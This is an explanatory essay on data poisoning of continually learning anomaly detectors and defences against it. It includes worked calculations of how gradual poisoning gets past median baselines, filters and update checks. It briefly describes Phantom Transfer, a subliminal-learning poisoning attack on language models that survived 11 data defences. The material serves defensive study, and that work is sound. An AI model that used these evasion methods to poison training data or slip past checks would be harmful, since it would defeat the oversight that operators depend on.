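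The attack also raises the standard deviation of the readings from 1.2 to 6.6, because the standard deviation depends on squared distances from the mean. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, is a robust alternative and stays at 1.

An estimate's breakdown point is the fraction of the data that an attacker must control to move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is practically zero for a mean, since one sufficiently extreme value is enough, and one half for a median. An attacker who added ten readings of 21 to the nine honest ones would move the median to 21.

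Rubinstein and colleagues applied this idea to PCA in their defence, ANTIDOTE. It looks for the directions in which traffic has the largest MAD instead of the largest variance, and it measures from a median instead of a mean. No efficient method finds the best directions exactly, so ANTIDOTE tries a grid of directions and repeatedly narrows the search around the best one.

It also sets the alert threshold differently. The usual formula assumes the traffic left unexplained by the main directions follows a bell curve. Rubinstein and colleagues found that large leftovers were more common than in a bell curve, so they fitted a distribution with longer tails, again using the median and the MAD.

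They tested both detectors on data from Abilene, a research network that linked 12 sites in the United States. The detectors trained on one week of traffic, to which the attacker had added junk, and then faced simulated attacks on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval of the following week. These are the results for ordinary PCA:

| Attacker's knowledge | Average increase in traffic | Attacks detected |
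|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | None | 96.3% |
| Current traffic on one link | 10% | 72% |
| Current and future traffic on all links | 10% | 62% |

With about 30% extra traffic, the attacker who knew everything could evade ordinary PCA more than 90% of the time. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on ANTIDOTE's model of normal traffic, and that ANTIDOTE protected nearly all of the routes. When nobody poisoned the data, its error rates were close to those of ordinary PCA. But the team had designed the attacks to increase variance, which matters most to ordinary PCA, so an attacker who planned for the MAD might do better.

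The six months of Abilene data also changed too much for ordinary PCA to work reliably from one week to the next. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore tested gradual poisoning on simulated weeks of data with no lasting change, so those tests did not require telling poisoning from drift.

A median would help the broker against an attacker with a moderate share. Suppose the baseline is the median of the last 500 accepted readings, and honest readings are spread evenly from 2% to 8%. By a rough calculation, an attacker with a 30% share could raise the alert line only to about 10.6%, and would need a share above 40% to get the 21% sale accepted. With the running mean, any share above 25% was enough.

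An attacker who controls every reading could defeat the median more easily. After 251 readings at 9%, the median jumps from 5% to 9%. Two more rounds get the sale accepted after 753 windows in total instead of 1,500, partly because this median drops its oldest readings first.

### Removing outliers before training

An operator who retrains in batches can also look for unusual items in the whole batch and remove them before training. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested this on linear classifiers, using attacks that earlier researchers had called optimal because they did the most damage. The poisoned examples were so unlike genuine ones that an outlier filter greatly reduced the damage.

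Label flipping is a simpler attack, in which the attacker gives the wrong labels to examples that still look genuine. It did less damage than the optimal attack to an unprotected classifier, but more to one protected by the filter, because the filter missed many of the flipped examples.

The attacker can also get poisoned points past some filters by placing them close together. Suppose a filter removes any reading that has no other reading within one percentage point. It would remove a lone reading of 21% but keep two of them, because each is within one point of the other.

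In 2018, Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang designed attacks that got past several common filters. They placed poisoned points close together and chose only points that would pass the filter. With only 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. The filters stopped attacks that didn't take them into account. A filter's success against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows about it.

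*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of images with text. The filter looks for shared patterns, because poisoned examples usually need something in common to influence training together. It sets how much to remove without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. Across 19 test configurations, it suppressed a range of attacks and kept substantially more clean data than some competing defences. But it also removed examples from collections that nobody had poisoned, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

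Paracha (2026) combined data cleaning with training on deliberately altered examples. Accuracy stayed above 90% across four types of model and three poisoning attacks. This is encouraging, but three attacks are a small sample.

The least favourable result for filters comes from language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) based an attack on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. The attack survived 11 defences that worked on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They argue that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker placed the poison can't filter it out, and they recommend examining the trained model as well. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that attacks can also get past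 defences in models that predict numbers.

Removing outliers would add little to the broker's existing alert rule. Gradual poisoning uses readings that are only slightly high, and honest trading produces some of those too. A search for shared patterns would flag the index funds as well as any nominee accounts it might find.

### Testing each example on trusted data

A filter can instead judge an example by its effect on the model. In the reject-on-negative-impact test, the operator trains the model with and without the new example, compares how the two versions perform on a trusted set, and discards the example if the version trained on it performs worse.

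The test comes from research on spam filters. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes an attack in which spam messages full of legitimate words made up 1% of a filter's training data. The filter then blocked 40% of legitimate mail. The test suits such messages because each one changes the scores of so many words that it may do measurable harm on its own.

Paudice and colleagues say the test works against some attacks but takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to retrain the model for every example. If a round of training takes 30 seconds, testing 10,000 examples takes almost three and a half days. The test can also give misleading results when there are few examples compared with the number of features.

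Gradual poisoning is harder to detect because each item changes the model so little. The first poisoned reading in the share-sale attack raises the mean by 0.008 points, and an honest reading of 8% raises it by 0.006. Neither causes a mistake on trusted readings between 2% and 8%, so the test accepts both.

Adding confirmed manipulations to the trusted set would make it more useful. If the set included a coordinated sale of 21%, the test would reject any reading that would make the model accept that sale, so the mean would stop just below 17%. The attacker could still get a slightly smaller sale accepted. A confirmed case at 12% would give much better protection by keeping the mean below 8%, but it would also stop the model from adapting if honest selling rose to 10%.

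### Limiting what one source can contribute

Many systems learn from several sources, such as customer accounts or computers, and some sources supply far more data than others. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) studies a shared detector that learned from 247 computers. Each computer counted how often one program started another. A central server added up the counts, and the detector treated rare combinations of common programs as suspicious. For example, a word processor that opens a command window may be a sign of a malicious email attachment.

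A single compromised computer could poison the detector by reporting that a suspicious combination had occurred many times, which made the combination look normal on every computer. The attack always worked when the researchers sent 20% more reports than they had calculated it would need. Some combinations needed only a few hundred or a few thousand extra reports, while the average computer reported about 91,000 program launches a day.

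Computers also differed greatly in how much data they reported, with one supplying about 25% of the total. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest giving every computer the same total weight, which would reduce that computer's share to 0.4%.

For the centre-and-radius detector, the benefit is easy to calculate. If N honest sources and k malicious ones have equal weight, the attacker's share is

ν = k/(N + k)

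and the ceiling on displacement, ν/(1 − ν), is simply k/N. With 100 honest accounts, one malicious account can move the centre by at most a hundredth of a radius, however much it trades.

An attacker can respond by getting more accounts. To have a 20% share alongside 100 honest accounts, the attacker needs 25 malicious ones. A criminal marketplace charged $50 for a stolen brokerage account in 2016, and at that price 25 would cost $1,250. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Strict identity checks make such attacks more expensive, but don't help if the accounts belong to real people who have lent their names.

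Equal weights can also fail against a single malicious source. Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, reports tests on the same kind of detector with data from 3,149 computers. Giving every computer equal weight and discarding the highest 10% of counts did not stop one attacker. At most five honest computers had reported any of the target combinations, so even a small false count could outweigh theirs.

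Taking the median of the reported counts stopped a single attacker, and so did discarding the highest half. But five compromised computers working together beat both methods on four of the five target combinations, and ten beat them on all five. Those ten were only 0.3% of all the computers but a majority of those reporting the target combination. So an attacker may need to outnumber only the honest sources that supply data about the target.

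The robust methods also made the detector worse at its normal job. They moved some rare and highly suspicious combinations into the most ordinary category, which is what the attacker was trying to do. Patel concludes that the methods aren't worth using for this detector.

A filter designed for the detector did better. It learned what a normal report from one computer looked like and discarded reports that differed too much. It detected all 1,000 poisoned reports in each single-attacker test. When an attack was split among 50 computers, it missed one report in one of the five tests. In three months of real use with no known attack, it discarded between 0.05% and 0.2% of the reports each day.

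Patel also describes 20 computers whose reports the filter repeatedly discarded. Three were running malicious programs for research or security testing, and one was malfunctioning. The other 16 were harmless, including servers doing routine maintenance. The tests didn't include an attacker who tried to make the reports look normal to the filter.

An operator can also compare each source's new data with its past data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this could expose large false reports but not those that added only a few hundred launches. This comparison also works poorly if the attacker controlled the source from the start.

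The broker could cap how often the model learns from each group of linked accounts. If the limit were one window in 20, a group's share would be at most 5%, and it could raise the mean by only about 0.2 points. But if the same people set up 12 groups that seemed unrelated, they would regain the 60% share that got the sale accepted in 39 trading days. The cap therefore depends on finding who controls and funds the accounts, which the broker also needs to know to detect the manipulation itself.

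### Checking a random sample

Trusted data can also help the operator decide what to keep. *SAGE* (2026) proposes cleaning training data according to its similarity to verified examples. This suits attacks whose data look different from genuine data. It could miss a poisoned reading of 8%, which would be similar to honest readings the broker had verified.

The broker might do better to verify some of the new readings. Suppose that each week, before the model learns from that week's 390 windows, the broker picks 20 at random and traces the accounts behind them. If an attacker set the reading in a fifth of the windows, the sample would have only about a 1% chance of missing all of those windows.

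An attacker with a 1% share would escape the check about 82% of the time but could hardly move the mean. Random checks are therefore most likely to find the attackers who can move it most.

The sample has to be random, because checking only windows that raised alerts would miss gradual poisoning. In each check, the investigator also has to find out who really controls the accounts. If those people fool the investigator, the poisoned readings enter the trusted data, and the broker is worse off than without the check.

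### Waiting for the outcome

The operator can also hold data back from training until later events show whether it was sound. The delay is short for a model that gets quick feedback. The invented trading model, for example, already has to wait only five minutes for each result.

Suppose the broker holds back every reading for the surveillance model for 21 trading days. This slows the attack even if nobody investigates, because the attacker has to wait for each rise in the alert line before going further. An attacker with full control would need about 96 trading days instead of 19 to get the 21% sale accepted. But the model also adapts more slowly to real change. If honest readings rose from 5% to 8%, the mean would take 40 trading days instead of 19 to make 95% of the adjustment.

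If an investigator confirms a manipulation during the wait, the broker can discard the group's readings before the model learns from them. This is simpler than trying to remove their influence afterwards. But investigations can take months, and the poisoned windows raised no alert, so there may be no investigation at all. In that case, the broker learns nothing new about the readings during the wait.

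## Defences that limit and check each update

Some poisoned data will get past any filter, so an operator can also limit how much each update changes the model and check the updated model before relying on it.

### Slower updates

The simplest limit is to learn less from each item. This requires a longer memory for a running mean, or a lower learning rate (the number that multiplies the slope in each training step) for a neural network.

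A longer memory delays poisoning and adaptation by the same factor. In the share-sale example, an attack with full control takes 19 trading days when the memory is 500 windows, and the model takes just as long to make 95% of its adjustment to a lasting change in honest selling. With a memory of 5,000 windows, both take 192 trading days.

A longer memory therefore only gives the broker more time to investigate, and the broker has to use that time. A six-month investigation would finish too late with the shorter memory but in time with the longer one.

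The broker could slow only the mean's upward movement, since the danger is that it rises. Suppose the mean moves 1/2,000 of the way towards a higher reading but still 1/500 of the way towards a lower one. If honest readings are exactly 5%, each pulls the mean back four times as hard as before, relative to the attacker's push. The attacker with a 60% share, who previously succeeded in 39 trading days, would stall once the alert line reached 10.5%. But the model would also adapt little to a real rise that affected only 60% of windows. If honest readings varied from 2% to 8%, the mean would settle at about 4%, below their true average.

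Capping the size of each update limits the damage from one extreme example but doesn't stop gradual poisoning, which uses small steps. In the two-meter detector, the first false reading raised the weight by 0.02, so a cap of 0.05 would have made no difference. A cap on total movement is more useful. If the broker's mean could rise by only one point a month without approval, the 12-point rise would take a year.

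Penalties on weight change can work in either way, depending on which weights they refer to. Suppose a weight starts at 1, poisoned data pull it towards 3, and the model minimises

(w − 3)² + 9(w − w_ref)²

If w_ref is the weight before the latest update, each update moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 3, so it eventually gets arbitrarily close. If w_ref is always the original weight, the weight stops at 1.2, even if 3 has become the correct value.

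### Stopping when false alarms rise

When false alarms exceed Kloft and Laskov's cap, the operator not only restores a safe baseline but also switches learning off for a time.

To choose the cap, they set a web-traffic detector to reject about one honest request in 1,000. They then ran poisoning attacks of up to 10,000 steps and measured false alarms on 500 requests kept out of training. They chose a cap of 0.5% so that the administrator would be alerted only to serious danger, not to every weak attack.

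With 500 requests, three false alarms exceed a cap of 0.5% and stop the detector from learning. At the normal false-alarm rate, a fresh sample of 500 would contain three or more about 1.4% of the time, so a daily check would stop the learning by chance about once every 70 days.

An attacker can also cause the stop deliberately. The rule is meant to count false alarms, but someone has to investigate an alert to know that it is false. Suppose the broker skips that step and stops learning whenever more than 2% of a week's 390 windows raise alerts. Eight conspicuous windows a week would then keep learning off. This could help the attacker in several ways:

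- If honest selling rises from an average of 5% to 8% while the baseline is frozen, about a third of honest windows raise alerts. The broker may respond by loosening the threshold or ignoring the model.
- An attacker with a 20% share can raise the alert line to 10%, but honest readings normally undo half of that shift within five days. If the stop freezes the current baseline instead of restoring an older one, the shift stays.
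- If the broker does restore an older baseline, it may be a more permissive one. A version saved when honest selling averaged 8% has an alert line of 12%.

Kloft and Laskov leave such "red herring" attacks out of their analysis. The broker can make the stop harder to exploit by counting only alerts that an analyst has confirmed as false and by having someone review every stop before learning resumes.

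### Comparing two successive updates

A model that learns one task after another can be checked after each task. A poisoned task tends to change the weights a lot, but so does the next clean task, because it moves the damaged model back toward its earlier state. The size of an update alone therefore isn't enough to identify a poisoned task.

Hu and Duan address this with task-to-task verification, which combines the latest two updates so that the effect of all earlier tasks cancels out. In their model that estimates a single number, where c is the weight of the old estimate, the score is the size of

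(latest update − c × previous update) / (1 − c)

and a little algebra shows that this equals the difference between the last two measurements. The table shows what happens if c is 0.5, the right answer is 10, honest measurements contain no noise and nobody intervenes.

| Task | Measurement | Estimate afterwards | Size of update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
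| Honest | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Honest | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Honest | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

The updates stay large for several tasks after the attack, but the score returns to zero as soon as neither of the last two tasks is poisoned. For models with many weights, the method does the same using matrices, and compares only the aspects of the model that both tasks' data can inform. A high score doesn't show which of the two tasks was poisoned, so the algorithm discards both updates.

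Hu and Duan prove that a model with this defence converges on the right answer, under these conditions:

- The number of poisoned tasks, K, stays fixed however many tasks there are.
- Every task has the same right answer.
- The model is linear, and the attacker changes only the labels.
- The defender knows how much honest labels vary.
- The tasks keep supplying information about every weight.

After T tasks, K of them poisoned, the average squared error is at most proportional to K²/(εT), where ε is the accepted chance of any false alarm during the run. K is squared because small errors that pass the check can add up. If the attacker poisons a constant fraction of tasks, K grows with T and the bound no longer shrinks as T increases.

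The proof also uses a very loose alarm threshold, because it allows for almost any kind of honest noise. In the single-number model, the threshold is about 63 for 100 tasks, a 5% chance of a false alarm and honest measurements with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise followed a bell curve, a threshold of about 5 would be enough. Hu and Duan give a tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

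Their experiments used a simpler rule, which raised an alarm when a score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five. They divided 50,000 training pictures into 100 tasks and poisoned ten of them. On CIFAR-100, they trained only the last layer of a network that could already recognise images. On CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch. The scores identified every poisoned task on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the defended model's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and a replay method called iCaRL learned more slowly without the defence.

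These attacks were abrupt. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers describing each picture. None of the experiments tested gradual poisoning, and the 2.5-times rule looks vulnerable to it because the rule compares each score with a running average, which earlier poisoned tasks can raise. If an attacker kept each score at 2.4 times the recent average, the sixth poisoned task could score more than ten times the original level without raising an alarm.

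### Reducing sensitivity to noise

Discarding suspicious updates is no use if the attacker poisons nearly every task, because the model would learn almost nothing. For this case, Hu and Duan propose a robust regulariser, a penalty on weight change that is stronger where noise would do more damage.

Some weights are easier to disturb than others. If a feature barely varies in the data, a little noise in the labels can greatly change the weight the model gives it. The attacker's best effect on a weight is

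s²M / γ

where s is the fraction of the gap to the new task's answer that the model covers, M is the average squared size of the noise, and γ measures how much the task's data reveal about the weight.

Suppose γ is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, and s is 0.1 for both. The attacker can cause an error of 0.0001M in the first weight or 0.01M in the second, and so targets the second. If the defender raises s to 0.2 for the first weight and lowers it to 0.02 for the second, the worst error in either weight is 0.0004M. That is 25 times smaller, but the model now learns the second, poorly measured weight five times more slowly.

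The defence assumes that the noise averages to zero and that the defender knows a limit on its size. Hu and Duan derive an exact formula for linear models whose tasks vary along the same directions. In a special case where the vulnerable directions don't change, they show that the upper bound on the error is lower than for a standard regulariser equivalent to EWC. Both bounds fall in proportion to 1/T, so the benefit is a tighter bound after the same number of tasks, T.

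The error fell faster with the robust regulariser in 500 simulated attacks on a problem with eight weights and ten tasks. The regulariser also preserved more accuracy than EWC or iCaRL on CIFAR-100 with noise in every task. In that test iCaRL, a replay method, did worse than EWC. It had done better than EWC when the attacker poisoned only ten tasks, probably because its stored examples were clean.

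Neither defence guarantees protection for the broker, because the share-sale attack is frequent and pushes the readings in one direction. Hu and Duan's impossibility theorem rules out a general guarantee against attacks with both properties.

### A frozen model for comparison

The broker could keep an unchanged copy of the original model and run it alongside the adaptive one. The adaptive model would still decide which alerts analysts see each day, and someone would separately review the cases where the two models disagreed, perhaps once a week.

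The frozen model's mean stays at 5%, so its alert line stays at 9%. In the fastest attack, the adaptive model accepts the second poisoned reading, 9.008%, but the frozen model raises an alert. By the end of the first day, the two models have disagreed on 77 of 78 windows. To avoid any disagreement, an attacker would have to keep every reading at or below 9%, and the adaptive model's alert line could then never rise above 13%.

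The frozen and adaptive models also disagree when honest readings change. If honest readings came to vary from 5% to 11%, the frozen model would raise about 26 alerts a day that the adaptive model would eventually stop raising. The reviewer must therefore be able to find out what changed, as an investigator could by tracing the accounts and questioning the customers. Another model trained on the same readings couldn't do this, nor could an analyst who saw only the readings.

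A frozen model may also become too inaccurate to be useful. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) measured this in network intrusion detection using balanced accuracy, the average of the fraction of attacks a model catches and the fraction of harmless traffic it lets through. A model trained on one Wednesday's traffic scored 51.8% on the following Friday's, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, because Friday's traffic included new kinds of attack. Most of its disagreements with an updated model would have been its own mistakes.

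The broker can replace an outdated reference, but only with a model trained on data that someone has verified. Otherwise, the new reference may include the poisoning it is supposed to reveal. Keeping references of several ages also helps, because a recent one may barely reveal a slow attack. The slower attack that copied the spread of honest readings took 77 trading days to raise the mean by 12 points. The mean would be only 0.8 points higher than that of a reference from the previous week, which the broker might dismiss as ordinary variation.

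### Testing a new version before using it

An operator who retrains a model periodically can test each new version before it replaces the current one. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied how to decide between the two versions, using three standard collections of network traffic. In their simplest test, both versions classify a small labelled sample, often only 32 connections, and the new version replaces the current one if it scores at least as well. A stricter test requires the new version to score higher.

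Testing each new version before installing it helped on average only when the new version had been trained on fewer examples than the current one. The researchers first trained the new version on 512 examples of each class, compared with 2,000 for the current version, and kept the traffic unchanged. Installing every new version without testing it lowered balanced accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points on average, and testing recovered some of that loss. When both versions had 2,000 examples of each class, installing every update did no measurable harm on average, and testing did not help on average.

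They also replayed recorded traffic in its original order. The table shows three of these replays, with gains in percentage points over a model that never updates. The formal test installs an update only when there is strong statistical evidence that the new version is better.

| Traffic | Balanced accuracy without updates | Gain from installing every update | Gain with the simple test | Gain with the formal test |
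|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wednesday, used on Friday | 51.8% | 35.3 | 27.6 | 0.9 |
| Trained and used on the same Wednesday | 84.7% | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on the first 20% | 82.9% | 8.4 | 9.9 | 10.8 |

A demanding test can leave a network less protected than installing every update without a test. Installing every update did at least as well as never updating in all 13 replays. The formal test did better than installing every update on the UNSW-NB15 traffic in the table, but it did worse (a gain of 6.9 points against 7.6) when the first model had been trained on 40% of that traffic. The test also blocked nearly all the improvement when the old model had stopped working.

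The experiments included no poisoning attacker, so they don't show how well testing works against poisoning. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also state that their tests offer no defence if someone has manipulated the labelled sample.

Gradual poisoning would probably pass the simple test. Suppose the broker retrains daily and the fastest attack raises the alert line by about 0.6 points between versions. Early in the attack, both versions make no mistakes on 32 honest readings between 2% and 8%, so they tie and the new one replaces the old. Rejecting ties would block the poisoned version, but it would also block most harmless updates. The sample is even less informative when attacks are rare. When attacks made up 1% of the traffic, about two-thirds of the 32-connection samples contained no attacks.

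Small losses can also add up if the broker compares each version only with the one before it. If each new version is allowed to score up to half a point lower than the last, 20 updates could lower the score by 10 points without any of them failing the test. The broker can prevent this by also comparing every new version with a fixed reference, using recent examples that someone has verified.

### Going back to a saved version

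Once the broker knows that someone has poisoned the model, the obvious repair is to restore an earlier version, which must have been saved before most or all of the attack.

In the fastest attack, the mean rises by about 0.62 percentage points a day. If the broker restores a version saved five days after the attack began, the mean is 8.1%. Honest readings of 5% are still within the acceptance region, so they gradually correct the model once the attacker is gone. If the saved version is from the tenth day, the mean is 11.2%, and the model rejects every honest reading and never recovers. The model can recover only if the restored version was saved by about the sixth day.

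The first poisoned update is hard to date, because gradual poisoning raises no alert and the first steps barely move the mean. Investigators can look for the first trade by the accounts they have identified, but the group may have used other accounts before. Restoring a much older version of the model is safer, but it loses everything the model has learned since, including real changes. The broker therefore needs to keep the readings as well as the saved models, so that it can retrain the restored model on the genuine readings.

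Hu and Duan's algorithm can undo only the latest two tasks, so it cannot reverse an attack that nobody noticed at the time. Even this limited undo can require a lot of storage. For a network with p weights, the exact method stores about 3p² numbers, or three trillion if p is a million. For their CIFAR-10 test, Hu and Duan used an approximation whose storage grows only in proportion to p.

An operator who knows which data were poisoned can try to remove their influence while keeping what was learned from the rest. Even for a running mean, subtracting the poisoned readings isn't enough, because the shifted baseline may have caused the system to reject honest readings it would otherwise have used. The operator has to restore the mean from before the attack and reprocess all later readings except the poisoned ones.

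The reliable way to remove the effect of poisoned data from a neural network is to retrain from a clean version on the remaining data. Machine unlearning tries to do the same with less computation, but both methods require knowing which data to remove. If the network replays stored examples, the operator has to delete the poisoned ones from the store too, or the network will learn from them again at the next update.

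### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires some protection of this kind for high-risk AI systems. If such a system keeps learning in use, its developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and they must take measures against any such feedback loops. A detector that learns only from data it has accepted arguably contains such a loop, because its own decisions determine what it learns next.

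The article deals with data poisoning separately. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It doesn't prescribe a method or specify how far a baseline may move, so a developer would have to justify choices such as the length of the memory or the age of the saved versions.

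These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

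The broker's surveillance model would probably fall outside these rules, because the Act's list doesn't include private firms' monitoring of trades. An AI safety component in a public water supply would be covered, although the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. So whether a plant's anomaly detector must comply may depend on whether it is meant to catch dangerous faults or only intruders.
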